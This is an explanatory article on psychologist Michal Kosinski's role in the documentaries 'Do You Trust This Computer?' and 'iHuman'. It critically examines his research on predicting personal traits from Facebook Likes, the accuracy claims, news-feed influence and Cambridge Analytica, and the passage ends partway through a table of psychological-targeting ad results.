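# Michal Kosinski in documentaries about artificial intelligence and data

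## The two films and Kosinski's part in them

Michal Kosinski is a psychologist at Stanford University who studies what computers can infer about people from the data they leave behind. He appears as an expert in two documentaries about artificial intelligence (AI): *Do You Trust This Computer?* (2018), by the American director Chris Paine, and *iHuman* (2019), by the Norwegian director Tonje Hessen Schei. He makes much the same argument in both films, that what people do online reveals their personality and politics, and that whoever knows a person's traits can influence that person. He says photographs of faces reveal such traits too. He concludes that privacy is already lost and that societies should prepare to live without it.

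Kosinski comes from Warsaw and earned his doctorate in psychology at the University of Cambridge, where he became deputy director of the Psychometrics Centre, a research group on psychological testing. He moved to Stanford as a postdoctoral researcher in computer science and is now an associate professor of organizational behavior at its business school. His best-known papers are about Facebook Likes and photographs of faces. Both directors also connect him with Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that used data harvested from Facebook profiles and closed in 2018. These two films are the only documentaries Kosinski lists on his website. He also lists television interviews and *Privacy*, a 2014 stage play that drew on his research.

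### Footprints, tests and traits

A digital footprint is the record a person leaves by using a device or service, such as a Like, a purchase, a search or a photograph. Most people leave these records without intending to reveal anything. Kosinski gives a Spotify playlist and a list of Amazon purchases as examples in the 2018 film, and in *iHuman* he adds credit card records, browsing histories and the language people use.

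In both films he uses the same image to convey how much data people produce. He says IBM estimated in 2012 that the average person leaves 500 megabytes of digital footprints a day, and that if one day's worth for all of humanity were printed double-sided in 12-point type, the stack would reach the sun four times over. That is too high by a factor of about ten. Seven billion people at 500 megabytes each produce 3.5 billion gigabytes. If a sheet holds about 6,000 characters on its two sides and is a tenth of a millimetre thick, the stack would be some 58 million kilometres high, well short of halfway to the sun. Little in his argument depends on the image, though, because the footprints he is best known for studying take up far less space. A list of a few hundred Likes is only a few kilobytes.

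Psychometrics is the measurement of psychological traits such as personality and intelligence, traditionally by questionnaire. A trait like conscientiousness can't be measured directly, so a test asks many small questions about it. A person might rate from 1 to 5 how well "I finish what I start" describes them. The psychologist adds up the answers about one trait and compares the total with other people's. A good test gives roughly the same score a month later, and the score should also be related to how the person behaves outside the test. Kosinski's definition in the 2018 film is broader than most because he counts political views among the traits.

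For personality, the standard set of traits is the Big Five:

- openness (curiosity about new ideas and experiences)
- conscientiousness (being organised and reliable)
- extraversion (being outgoing)
- agreeableness (being considerate and trusting)
- neuroticism (being prone to worry and low moods)

Each of the five traits is a scale, and most people fall near the middle, so the result is five scores rather than a personality "type". Kosinski mentions openness, conscientiousness and neuroticism when he explains his research to Paine. He says his idea was to skip the questionnaire and estimate the scores from existing digital footprints.

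### *Do You Trust This Computer?* (2018)

Paine had made two films about electric cars, *Who Killed the Electric Car?* and *Revenge of the Electric Car*. He wrote in his *Director's Statement* for the new film's website that, after several films on what smart technology could improve, he wanted to explore "the shadow side of tech". The 78-minute film covers medical imaging, job losses, humanoid robots, autonomous weapons, superintelligence, the stock market crash of May 2010 and the 2016 elections. In *Do You Trust this Computer?*, Anderson (2018) lists 26 participants, of whom Elon Musk is the most famous. Others include the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Andrew Ng, the physicist Max Tegmark, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and Jonathan Nolan, co-creator of the television series *Westworld*.

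The film premiered in April 2018 at the Regency Village Theater in Westwood, Los Angeles, according to What Not to Doc's *In Theatres* (2018), and a wider cinema release followed on 17 August. Between the two, Musk paid for anyone to stream it free during its first weekend, which probably did more for the film's audience than any other showing. "It's a very important subject", he said in a statement published in BroadwayWorld's *DO YOU TRUST THIS COMPUTER Documentary Now Streaming Online for Free* (2018). BroadwayWorld reported that the offer would end at midnight on Saturday, but Musk gave the end as Sunday night in a tweet reproduced by Fortune (2018).

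Rotten Tomatoes' *Do You Trust This Computer?* lists 13 reviews of the film, 69% of them favourable. The usual complaint was that Paine had put too many people into too little time. The Los Angeles Times' *'Do You Trust This Computer?' lays out a scary case* (2018) called the film lively but "breezy to a fault", with articulate interviewees who never get beyond the basics. Vice's *'Do You Trust This Computer' Is a Documentary That Taught Me Nothing* was harsher. It called the film "a montage of soundbites" and objected that most of the speakers treat the future of AI as inevitable, while Paine never asks them why it has to be.

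### *iHuman* (2019)

Schei's 99-minute film had its world premiere at the International Documentary Film Festival Amsterdam in November 2019, according to IDFA's *iHuman* (2019). The American distributor's page, ROCO Films' *iHUMAN*, also lists 90- and 60-minute versions and selections at the CPH:DOX and Hot Docs festivals. The production's own description, in the British Council's *iHuman*, is "a political thriller about artificial intelligence, power and social control". Much of the film is about surveillance, with long sequences on Google's work for the Pentagon, predictive policing in the United States and the monitoring of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Animated graphics of a growing, shape-changing structure represent AI.

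Schei, who directed *iHuman* (2019), told Business Doc Europe that she had spent close to five years inside the AI industry. She hoped for medical benefits but thought the problems far outweighed them. She said most of the money in AI was going into "spying, brainwashing and killing", and someone in the film uses almost the same three words.

*iHuman* drew fewer reviews than Paine's film. Rotten Tomatoes lists only five, three of them favourable, so the score of 60% means very little. Cath Clarke of The Guardian gave it three stars out of five and thought its real achievement was the range and calibre of the interviews. Tegmark and Russell appear again, with the technology journalist Kara Swisher and the human rights lawyer Philip Alston, but the British Council entry lists only three people as principal cast: Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks; Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist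 at OpenAI; and Kosinski.

### What he says on screen

The two films are not equally well documented. The Film Collaborative's dialogue list for the first, *Do You Trust This Computer?*, names the speakers. The list is headed "Theatrical Cut" and its file name has a June 2018 date, so its wording may differ in places from the version streamed in April. The two versions were probably close, since the Los Angeles Times in April and Anderson in August both gave a length of 78 minutes.

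An unofficial transcript of *iHuman* accompanies an essay by Piroddi in *iHuman (2019)*. It doesn't name the speakers or describe what is on screen, but most of Kosinski's part is easy to identify. He refers to "my work" and calls himself a psychologist, and the passage about IBM and the stack of paper is nearly word for word the same as one in the 2018 film, whose dialogue list attributes it to him.

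Reviews are not always reliable. The Business Doc Europe reviewer attributes a remark about algorithms driving polarisation to Kosinski, but the closest sentence in the transcript is worded differently and comes well after his passage on voters ends. Taylor's (2020) review, *iHuman (2019)*, calls Sutskever a "psychographic specialist", which sounds much more like Kosinski.

Directly after Kosinski's last words in the transcript, a speaker asks what Josef Mengele, the Auschwitz doctor who selected prisoners for the gas chambers, would have done with facial recognition. The transcript doesn't name the speakers, so the remark looks like Kosinski's own conclusion. Business Doc Europe attributes it to Věra Jourová, then a European Commissioner, and there is no good reason to attribute it to Kosinski.

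In the 2018 film Kosinski has twelve short speeches, about 450 words in all, or perhaps three minutes. In the first of two early speeches, he explains that algorithms can turn innocent-looking digital footprints into "intimate profiles". In the second, he talks about the stack of paper. Between the two, the Stanford computer scientist Jerry Kaplan says that companies may know more about you than your mother does. Paine quoted Kaplan's line rather than Kosinski's when he wrote about digital footprints in his *Director's Statement*.

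Kosinski does not appear again until the end of the film, where he has the other ten speeches. Five of them are about AI in general and the Facebook news feed, the software that chooses and orders the posts a user sees. He says that nobody fully understands how such systems work, and that Facebook's system has only one task, to keep people engaged. These subjects are not closely related to his own research, and nobody on screen has yet explained who he is.

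Nolan says that, "if we believe the hype", Brexit and Donald Trump's election both lead back to software "created by a professor at Stanford", and Paine cuts to Kosinski on the campus. Kosinski replies that he described the possibility in 2013 and warned against it. The journalist Hannes Grassegger describes Kosinski's years at Cambridge, and Kosinski defines psychometrics and explains his idea of replacing questionnaires with digital footprints. His last two speeches are about faces. He says that software that reads religion, politics or sexual orientation from a profile picture could be a matter of life and death in less free countries, and ends by saying, "I think there's no going back." The film then shows a clip from the science fiction film *Ex Machina*.

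Kosinski speaks in three longer segments of *iHuman*. The first begins with the paper stack and a forecast that by 2025 each person will generate 62 gigabytes a day. He says that every kind of footprint he has studied allowed accurate predictions of behaviour and intimate traits when there was enough of it. The next lines, probably also his given their position, explain how a computer can find the political message that would persuade each voter. After news clips about Cambridge Analytica, he says that the firm once described its models as based on his work, that hundreds of companies use such methods, and that journalists ask him how he feels about having elected Trump. He supposes he has to live with "being blamed for all of it".

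The second stretch, on faces, is about 400 words long, nearly as many as he has in the whole of Paine's film. He presents results, saying "here you can see" as he compares the average facial outlines of gay and straight people. He calls the software's accuracy terrible news for gay people everywhere, says his mission is to warn, and mentions death threats. He then says he would next like to try detecting depression or suicidal thoughts from a face, perhaps with station cameras, and predicting who will commit a crime. He ends by admitting that his warnings may "give some people new ideas".

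The third comes near the end of the film. Kosinski answers critics who compare his research to physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from the face, and then says that privacy is gone and that societies should prepare for a "Post-Privacy Age".

The two films treat Kosinski differently, partly in how much time they give him. Paine uses him as one of 26 experts, often for a sentence or two that another speaker then completes, and the viewer learns almost nothing about what the research has meant for him. His last line is a fair example of the sense of inevitability that annoyed the reviewer for Vice. Schei gives him enough time to emerge as a character, and a less comfortable one, who warns about algorithms that expose people but is also curious to see how much more they can expose. Later in the film, after he imagines predicting crime from faces and Likes, another speaker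 discusses the same prospect, describing experts who judge whether a baby will become a criminal, and says it would make for "a really grim society". This works as a reply to Kosinski, though it is hard to tell from a transcript whether Schei meant it as one.

Reviewers of *iHuman* disagreed about Kosinski. Taylor saw him as a "good guy" who protects people from algorithms. Business Doc Europe's reviewer introduced him as controversial, and Halifax Bloggers' *#LDF2020 Review — iHuman* (2020) describes him as the psychologist whose work "helped inspire Cambridge Analytica". Kosinski says on his website that he was behind the first press report on Cambridge Analytica, in 2015, but both *iHuman* and Paine's film leave this out.

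## Predicting personal traits from digital footprints

In the 2018 film, Kosinski calls the profiles that algorithms can draw from playlists and purchases "very detailed and very accurate", according to The Film Collaborative's dialogue list. He goes further in *iHuman*, saying that with enough digital footprints "you can accurately predict future behavior", according to the transcript. He said much the same about Likes in a talk at the Computer History Museum, as Miyamoto reported in *AI, Social Media Data & Politics Collide* (2017).

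In statistics, "predicting" something means estimating it from other information, even if it happened years ago. Guessing a stranger's age from their record collection counts as a prediction. Kosinski's best-known studies of Likes make predictions of this kind, but most viewers will have understood him to mean forecasts.

### The myPersonality data and the 2013 study

The data came from myPersonality, a Facebook app that David Stillwell launched in 2007 as a graduate student. It offered 25 psychological tests and showed people their scores. Kosinski told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015) that Stillwell invited 150 of his Facebook friends, and that four years later 6 million people had taken part. By then almost 200 researchers at more than 100 institutions had used the data. In 2018 Facebook suspended the app, and New Scientist reported that a login posted publicly online had left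 the data of about three million users open to anyone for about four years.

*Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) draws on the Likes of 58,466 American volunteers from the app. The researchers built a table with a row for each volunteer and a column for each of 55,814 Likes, and put a 1 wherever a volunteer had clicked that Like and a 0 everywhere else. The average volunteer had 170 Likes, so about 10 million of the table's more than 3 billion cells contained a 1.

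A table that wide and that empty is awkward to use directly, because a model can easily fit coincidences among rare Likes instead of real patterns. So the researchers shrank it with singular-value decomposition, which finds groups of columns that tend to go together and summarises them in a few new columns, called components. If people who Like one rapper tend to Like several others, one component might give all of them a large weight, and a fan of any of them would score high on it. This reduced the description of each volunteer from 55,814 numbers to 100. For sexual orientation, drug use and parents' separation, where fewer people had supplied the answer, the researchers kept only 30.

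The last step was ordinary regression. For age, the model has the form

age = α + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀

where the Cs are a volunteer's 100 numbers and the computer chooses α and the βs to fit the known ages as closely as possible. For traits with two possible answers, such as gender, the researchers used logistic regression, which gives a probability instead. They split the volunteers into ten parts, fitted the model on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. This matters because a model with 100 adjustable weights will always look good on the people used to fit it.

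### What the accuracy figures mean

For traits with two possible values, the measure of accuracy is the AUC ("area under the curve"). An AUC of 0.88 means that if one gay man and one straight man are picked at random from the volunteers, the model has an 88% chance of rating the gay man as more likely to be gay. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. Kosinski and colleagues write in their abstract that the model "correctly discriminates" between gay and straight men in 88% of cases, which is easy to misread as saying that it labels 88% of men correctly. In real use, the model would not be given pairs known to contain one gay man and one straight man.

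For traits measured on a scale, the researchers used the correlation between the predicted and actual scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Trait | Source of the true answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| African American or white | Researchers' inspection of profile pictures | AUC 0.95 |
| Gender | Facebook profile | AUC 0.93 |
| Sexual orientation (men) | "Interested in" field on profile | AUC 0.88 |
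| Democrat or Republican | Facebook profile | AUC 0.85 |
| Christian or Muslim | Facebook profile | AUC 0.82 |
| Sexual orientation (women) | "Interested in" field on profile | AUC 0.75 |
| Relationship status; use of alcohol, drugs or cigarettes | Profile; online surveys | AUC 0.65 to 0.73 |
| Parents still together when the volunteer was 21 | Online survey | AUC 0.60 |
| Age | Facebook profile | Correlation 0.75 |
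| Openness | 20-question personality test | Correlation 0.43 |
| Extraversion | 20-question personality test | Correlation 0.40 |
| Intelligence | Raven's matrices, a test of visual puzzles | Correlation 0.39 |
| Other Big Five traits; life satisfaction | Questionnaires | Correlation 0.17 to 0.30 |

Correlations and AUCs are hard to compare at a glance. *Toward Psychoinformatics* squares the correlations from the 2013 results and gets 16% for a correlation of 0.40, which means that Likes account for about a sixth of the variation in people's scores. A correlation can also be converted into something like an AUC. If scores follow a bell curve, a model with a correlation of 0.43 will put two random people in the right order of openness about 64% of the time. That is well below the 85% for telling Democrats from Republicans, although ordering people by openness is slightly harder because many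 pairs are nearly tied.

Kosinski and colleagues made their result for openness look better by comparing it with the reliability of the 20-question personality test. When the same people took the test twice, their openness scores correlated at only 0.50, so the researchers concluded that Likes are "roughly as informative" as the test itself. This is true of that test, but 0.50 is poor for a personality questionnaire, so the result owes as much to the test's weakness as to the predictive power of Likes. For the other traits, the predictions reached roughly half the test's own reliability.

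The results for group membership are much stronger, and they don't depend on people explicitly revealing which group they belong to. Fewer than 5% of the users the researchers labelled as gay had Liked anything explicitly gay, such as the No H8 Campaign. The model relied on popular Likes that are each only a weak clue, such as Britney Spears or *Desperate Housewives*. Some Likes have no obvious connection to the trait they predict, such as "Curly Fries", which was among the best predictors of high intelligence.

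However, the study can't show how well the model would work on men who hide their sexual orientation, the people Kosinski worries about most. The gay men in the study had said on their Facebook profiles that they were interested only in men. Men who hide their orientation may be careful about what they Like, or have different tastes from men who are out. The volunteers were also young (25.6 years old on average), and 62% of them were women.

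"Very accurate" fairly describes the results for gender and ethnic origin, and is defensible for political party and male sexual orientation. It is wrong for personality, which is a problem for the 2018 film because Kosinski uses personality as his example when he explains his research. "Detailed" is easier to defend, since one list of Likes gave some information about every trait the researchers tried to predict. The study did not test forecasts of behaviour. The closest it came was predicting drinking, smoking and drug use, which were habits the volunteers reported in a survey.

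The study covered only Likes. Kosinski and colleagues argued that searches, browsing histories and purchases carry similar information, and cited earlier work by others that predicted personality from music collections and websites, so the Spotify example has some basis. Later research on social media mostly found accuracy in the same range. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier studies) by Azucar and colleagues that found correlations from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. Income is about as predictable as openness. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) reached a correlation of 0.43 using the Likes and status updates of 2,623 Americans.

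### Computers against friends and spouses

In Paine's film, after Kosinski discusses Spotify and Amazon, Jerry Kaplan says that companies know more about you than your mother does. *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, a 2015 study by Wu Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, comes closest to testing this claim. Its 86,220 volunteers had taken a 100-question Big Five personality test on myPersonality. For about 17,600 of them, a Facebook friend had also filled in a 10-question version describing the volunteer. The researchers trained a model to predict the volunteers' own scores from their Facebook Likes, then compared the model's predictions and the friends' ratings with those scores.

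The model was more accurate than the friends, with an average correlation of 0.56 against 0.49. At those levels, the model would correctly rank two people on a trait about 69% of the time, and the friends about 66%. Part of the improvement on the 2013 results probably comes from the longer questionnaire, which measures each trait with less noise.

The study became famous for figures obtained by varying how many Likes the model could use. The model needed 10 Likes to be more accurate than a work colleague, 70 for a friend or flatmate, 150 for a family member and 300 for a spouse. The average person in the sample had 227, so for most of them a spouse was still more accurate. The accuracy figures for the human judges came from an earlier meta-analysis of different people, not the Facebook users whose Likes the model used.

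"More accurate" here means closer to people's own answers about themselves on a questionnaire. The model had an advantage because the researchers had trained it on tens of thousands of completed questionnaires, while the friends answered only ten questions and had no practice. If a wife rates her husband as less conscientious than he rates himself, the difference counts as her error, even though she may be right.

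Youyou and colleagues tried to get round this problem by testing how well each set of judgements predicted 13 other things about the volunteers, including substance use, health and political attitudes. The model's judgements did better than the friends' on 12 of them. This is better evidence than the headline result, but several of the 13 concerned Facebook itself, such as how active people were on it and how many friends they had there, which gave Likes an obvious advantage. The findings show that a few hundred Likes can describe five broad traits about as well as people close to you can, which is surprising but falls far short of showing that a company knows you better than your mother does.

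### How much data is enough

In *iHuman*, Kosinski says that prediction requires "enough of this data", and he uses the paper stack to convey how much there is. The studies suggest that very little data is enough. In 2013 the researchers took 500 users with at least 300 Likes each and gave the model random selections of their Likes, starting with one. Predictions from a single Like were noticeably better than guessing, and each further Like improved them less than the one before.

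The height of the stack depends on an assumption that he doesn't mention. If each byte is printed as one character of text, the stack falls well short of the sun. Printing the eight ones and zeros in each byte instead makes the stack eight times as tall, enough to reach the sun about three times over. With some 2,300 characters per page rather than 3,000, it would get there four times, as he says, which is probably how somebody arrived at the number.

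The 500 megabytes are harder to trace. IBM's *Smarter Computing* (2011), a newspaper advertisement, put the world's output at 2.5 quintillion bytes a day, or about 357 megabytes for each of 7 billion people. That total would come to 500 megabytes each only if the population were 5 billion. Either amount is far more than a person's digital footprint. The statistician Thomas Lumley, who followed the figure's continued use in *Tracing a data factoid* (2016), noted that it is plausible if it counts everything anyone stores permanently, including cat videos and the output of the Large Hadron Collider.

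The forecast in *iHuman* of 62 gigabytes per person per day in 2025 has a clearer origin. Seagate's *Total Worldwide Data Will Swell to 163ZB by 2025* (2017) announced a forecast by the market researcher IDC of 163 zettabytes for the year, and 163 zettabytes shared among 7.2 billion people over 365 days is 62 gigabytes each. As a forecast it did rather well, and was if anything too low. IDC's chief executive, Lorenzo Larini, in *Flying Blind in a 17 PB/s Data Storm* (2026), gives 6.9 petabytes a second for 2025, which works out at about 73 gigabytes a day for each of 8.2 billion people. (The figure in Next Big Idea Club's *The Nosy Neighbor is Your Web Browser*, 6 gigabytes an hour, would be twice that.)

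Kosinski is wrong about whose data it is. According to Seagate's own headline, businesses would create and manage most of it. IDC separately expected connected devices to generate 79.4 zettabytes in 2025, mainly from video equipment such as surveillance cameras. According to Larini, only a tenth of all data is original content. A person's Likes, searches and purchases are a tiny part of the 62 gigabytes.

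### Reading traits from posts and chats

Kosinski also counts language among the footprints he has studied, and the technology has changed most in this area since the films. Researchers have long estimated personality from writing. *Personality prediction from task-oriented and open-domain human–machine dialogues* mentions an early collection of 2,468 anonymous essays, each labelled with its author's Big Five traits. Until recently, such work needed labelled examples for training, just as the 2013 study needed thousands of completed questionnaires. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can guess a writer's traits without being given such examples, so anyone with a few pages of a stranger's writing can ask it to do so.

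Large language models' guesses about personality from Facebook posts are no better than guesses from Likes. In *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users* (2024), Heinrich Peters and Sandra Matz had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate 1,000 myPersonality users from their Facebook posts. The ratings had an average correlation of 0.29 with the users' own test scores. In another study that year, Peters, Moran Cerf and Matz had GPT-4 chat with people and then rate their personalities. The average correlation was 0.44 when they told it to draw out information about personality and 0.22 when they asked for a more natural chat. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025), Jianfeng Zhu and colleagues tried three newer models on 555 interviews, and the best correlation for any trait was 0.27.

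For *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues asked GPT-4 to infer details such as location, age, occupation and income from the comments of 520 Reddit users. Its first guess was right about 85% of the time, and its top three guesses included the right answer 95% of the time. In one of the researchers' examples, a commuter complains about waiting to make a "hook turn", a manoeuvre that points to Melbourne. The researchers had worked out the answers by reading the comments themselves, so the test covers only details that a patient human could also find. GPT-4 found them at about a hundredth of the cost, and current models are far more capable. Kosinski's "very accurate" is therefore closer to the truth for such details now than when he said it, but the correlations for personality, from Likes or from text, still mostly lie between 0.2 and 0.6.

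## News feeds, targeted messages and Cambridge Analytica

Knowing people's traits gives a company or a campaign power over them only if it can use that knowledge to change what they do. In the 2018 film, Kosinski addresses this step by talking about AI in general. "No one really understands how it works", he says in The Film Collaborative's dialogue list. He includes the people who build it, because a system has "millions of elements". He says they give the system a goal without specifying how to reach it, and it "develops on its own".

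### The news feed and false news

Kosinski uses the Facebook news feed as an example. If false stories keep people engaged, the software will show them more, because it can't detect that they are false. He doesn't blame the engineers, who he says dislike fake news because it is "very bad business" but can't read every story themselves.

This is a sound description of machine learning. Engineers choose what to measure, and training finds settings that raise the measurement, sometimes in ways nobody expected. But Facebook's feed was less mysterious than he makes it sound. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding social media recommendation algorithms* compares such systems to cars and smartphones, which outsiders can understand even though many details are secret. The former employee Frances Haugen revealed some of Facebook's details when she leaked internal documents. In the formula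 Facebook adopted in 2018, a like earned a post one point, an emoji reaction five and a long comment as many as 30. People chose those numbers, so when Kosinski says that AI "just had a mission", he leaves out the managers who set the mission and could have set a different one.

Kosinski's claim is better supported for individual cases. According to UBC Sauder, the University of British Columbia's business school, even the creators of Facebook's advertising algorithms can't fully explain why a particular person saw a particular ad.

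The evidence on false news is mixed. Around the 2020 US election, academics and Facebook's parent company, Meta, changed the feeds of tens of thousands of volunteers. When they removed reshared posts, people saw much less political content from untrustworthy sources, according to Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies*. One would expect that from Kosinski's account. But when they replaced the algorithm with a chronological feed, people saw more untrustworthy content. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues later pointed out in *Science* that Facebook had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the experiment, so its algorithm was probably showing less of it than usual.

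### Can a small change move millions of votes?

According to the transcript published with Piroddi's essay, a speaker in *iHuman* says that by slightly changing Facebook's software "you can move the opinions and hence, the votes of millions of people". The speaker is probably Kosinski, given where the line appears.

The best support for this predates the film. On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million Americans a reminder to vote, with pictures of friends who had already voted. Robert Bond and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2012 that the reminder brought out about 340,000 more voters. That is a large effect for a small change, but it was an effect on turnout rather than on people's opinions.

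The 2020 experiments did look at opinions. Munger's *Do Echo Chambers Cause Echo Chambers?* describes one in which researchers cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users. Neither this nor the other feed changes shifted people's basic political attitudes. AlgorithmWatch's *Op-Ed on questionable Meta study* warned that the research design had limits. For Kosinski's claim, the main limit is sample size. An experiment on 23,000 people could easily miss a shift of half a percentage point in how they vote, which would be about 800,000 people among the nearly 160 million Americans who voted in 2020.

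More recent experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of about 1,200 Americans before the 2024 election. Ten days of seeing more or fewer hostile partisan posts changed how warmly people felt towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) assigned American users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks. People who switched to the algorithmic feed became somewhat more conservative on several current issues, but their party identification did not change. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, apparently because people kept following the accounts it had led them to.

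So a feed can change some opinions, which makes Kosinski's claim more plausible than it looked after the 2020 experiments. Nobody has shown that a slight change to a feed changed millions of votes, and a change that pushed people in both directions could leave an election's result unchanged.

### Cambridge Analytica in the two films

Paine introduces Cambridge Analytica through clips of its chief executive, Alexander Nix. Nix says the firm has four or five thousand data points on every American adult, and links its methods to Ted Cruz's rise from under 5% to over 35% in the race for the 2016 Republican nomination. Jonathan Nolan, who tells most of the story, hedges almost everything. He describes the firm's abilities "according to its own hype", calls Brexit a "supposed client", and says the firm "allegedly" used AI.

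He also hedges his claim that Brexit and Trump's election trace back to a Stanford professor's software, but the film undermines the hedge by cutting to Kosinski. The claim is wrong in most respects. Kosinski did the research at Cambridge, Stillwell built the app that collected the data, and there is no evidence that the firm used their software. Instead of correcting the claim, Kosinski says he described in 2013 that "what they are doing is possible", which accepts that they were doing it. His study of Likes that year warned that others could predict people's traits without their consent, but it didn't test whether anyone could use the predictions to persuade them.

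The next speaker is Hannes Grassegger, who, with Mikael Krogerus, wrote the magazine article that made Kosinski's supposed link to Trump's victory famous. Paine doesn't tell viewers this. He also doesn't mention that a 2017 paper Kosinski co-wrote cites the article for the claim that one campaign used psychological profiles to keep people from voting, with the caveat that the truth of the story is uncertain.

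In *iHuman*, Kosinski talks about Cambridge Analytica from a car. The Correspondent describes him saying that he has to deal with being blamed for everything, then gazing into the distance with "a glimpse of a smile." He says the firm once described its models as based on his work. But according to Morgan (2018), in *Michal Kosinski*, it told the Swiss publication *Das Magazin* that it had had no dealings with him and used a different method. The firm may well have said both.

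He also says in *iHuman* that the firm was only one of hundreds, which fits what he told Morgan in 2018. He called its staff "novices" and said that the people who worked for Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton were much better at targeting voters but knew not to talk about it.

### What happened at Cambridge

Much of what is known about Kosinski's contact with the firm comes from Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist who ran a different laboratory at Cambridge. Kogan told MPs in the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018) that he met SCL, Cambridge Analytica's parent, early in 2014. SCL wanted the myPersonality data, so he introduced the company to Stillwell. Stillwell decided not to sell because he had told users that the data was for academic research.

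According to Kogan, he, Stillwell and Kosinski then proposed another plan, in which Kogan would collect new Facebook data and the Psychometrics Centre's existing models would turn it into personality scores. SCL had talked of a budget of about $2 million, and Kogan set aside $500,000 for the Centre. When SCL refused to pay that much, Kogan suggested $100,000, but the Centre turned it down, and SCL told him to remove the Centre from the project. Kogan and a colleague built their own models, and he says he learned the necessary machine learning in a week.

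In *Das Magazin*'s version, which Morgan summarises, Kosinski broke off contact when he found out which company Kogan was representing and that it worked to influence elections. This account and Kogan's can't both be complete. Kogan had reason to be unkind, since the Centre had complained about him and he was under attack, and he told the MPs that the Centre lost its place through "greed". But SCL mentioned a February 2014 meeting with Stillwell to discuss using myPersonality in a letter to the university that June, which supports the beginning of Kogan's story.

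Kosinski complained formally to the university, calling Kogan's approach "highly unethical". Kogan remembers a complaint from John Rust, the Centre's director, that was mostly about money. The dispute led to legal undertakings that barred the project from using the Centre's work, and in 2017 Kogan confirmed that SCL had never used any of the Centre's data or models. In November 2014 Kosinski contacted The Guardian and gave it documents about Kogan and SCL. The resulting article, published in December 2015, was the first press report on SCL's use of Facebook data.

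No official investigation in Britain or the United States has identified Kosinski as involved with Cambridge Analytica. He never worked for it, as Andrews (2018) also notes in *The Science Behind Cambridge Analytica*. *Is the Use of Personality Based Psychometrics by Cambridge Analytical Psychological Science's "Nuclear Bomb" Moment?* nevertheless repeats the claim that the Psychometrics Centre played a "pivotal role". This is fair only if it refers to the idea, since Kogan says that predicting personality from Likes, which he had discussed with Stillwell and Kosinski, became the foundation of his project. The films are unfair to Kosinski in suggesting that he made the firm's software, although their omission of the negotiations works in his favour.

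### What the firm bought

Kogan set up a company to collect the data, and SCL covered the cost. SCL paid about $800,000 directly to the survey firm Qualtrics, which recruited between 200,000 and 300,000 people to take a survey and log in with Facebook for three or four dollars each, according to *Written evidence submitted by Aleksandr Kogan* (2018). At the time, Facebook also let apps collect data about a user's friends, so the number of people affected reached tens of millions. Facebook estimated it at up to 87 million, and Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), later put it at 30 million. SCL received names, locations, birth dates and personality scores, but not the full lists of Likes.

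Nix at first denied to MPs that his firm had received data from Kogan's company, but he admitted it in June 2018 (Research Live, 2018). SCL told Kogan that it had used the data for Cruz. Kogan thought it unlikely that Trump's campaign had also used the data, partly because he had heard that Cruz's team was unhappy with the product. The ICO found that the firm had no part in the Brexit referendum campaign beyond some early enquiries, although *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* still says that it worked for Vote Leave. The ICO also found that the firm had mostly used ordinary, widely available methods, and that some of its staff doubted the results.

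Kogan was harsher about his own scores, writing that they were right about all five traits for about 1% of people and wrong about all five for about 6%. He told the MPs that the idea of the data being accurate was "scientifically ridiculous", according to Guernsey Press' *Facebook data in Cambridge Analytica row ‘highly inaccurate’, says academic* (2018). He also said that SCL would have made smaller errors by assuming that everybody was average.

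The scores could still have been useful. If predicted scores vary as much as the real ones and have a correlation of *r* with them, the average squared error is 2(1 − *r*), in units where guessing the average for everyone gives an error of 1. At a correlation of 0.4, about what Kosinski's own model achieved for extraversion, the error is 1.2, which is worse than guessing the average. But the scores would still put two random people in the right order more often than not, and an advertiser choosing between two messages needs only the order. Kogan's figures show that the firm couldn't know individual voters well, but they don't show whether rough knowledge of many people is enough.

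### Does psychological targeting work?

The best-known evidence that it does is *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017), which cites Grassegger and reports three advertising campaigns the researchers ran on Facebook. Advertisers there couldn't select people by personality, but they could select them by Likes. So the researchers used myPersonality to find Likes typical of extraverts, such as "Making People Laugh", or of introverts, such as "Stargate", and aimed ads at people with at least one of them. They never saw any individual's data.

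The first campaign advertised a beauty retailer to British women aged 18 to 40. An ad for extraverts showed a woman dancing, with the line "Dance like no one's watching (but they totally are)". An ad for introverts used the line "Beauty doesn't have to shout." Each audience was shown both kinds of ad, though each woman was meant to see only one kind. The second campaign tested ads for a crossword app in the same way, with openness as the personality trait. In the third, the researchers advertised a puzzle game to an audience they knew to be introverted, and compared a restful ad with the company's usual one.

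| Campaign | People reached | Purchases or installs per 100,000, matching ad | Purchases or installs per 100,000, other ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty retailer | 3,129,993 | 15 | 10 |
| Crossword app | 84,176 | 661 | 507 |
| Puzzle game | 534,250 | 374 | 324 |

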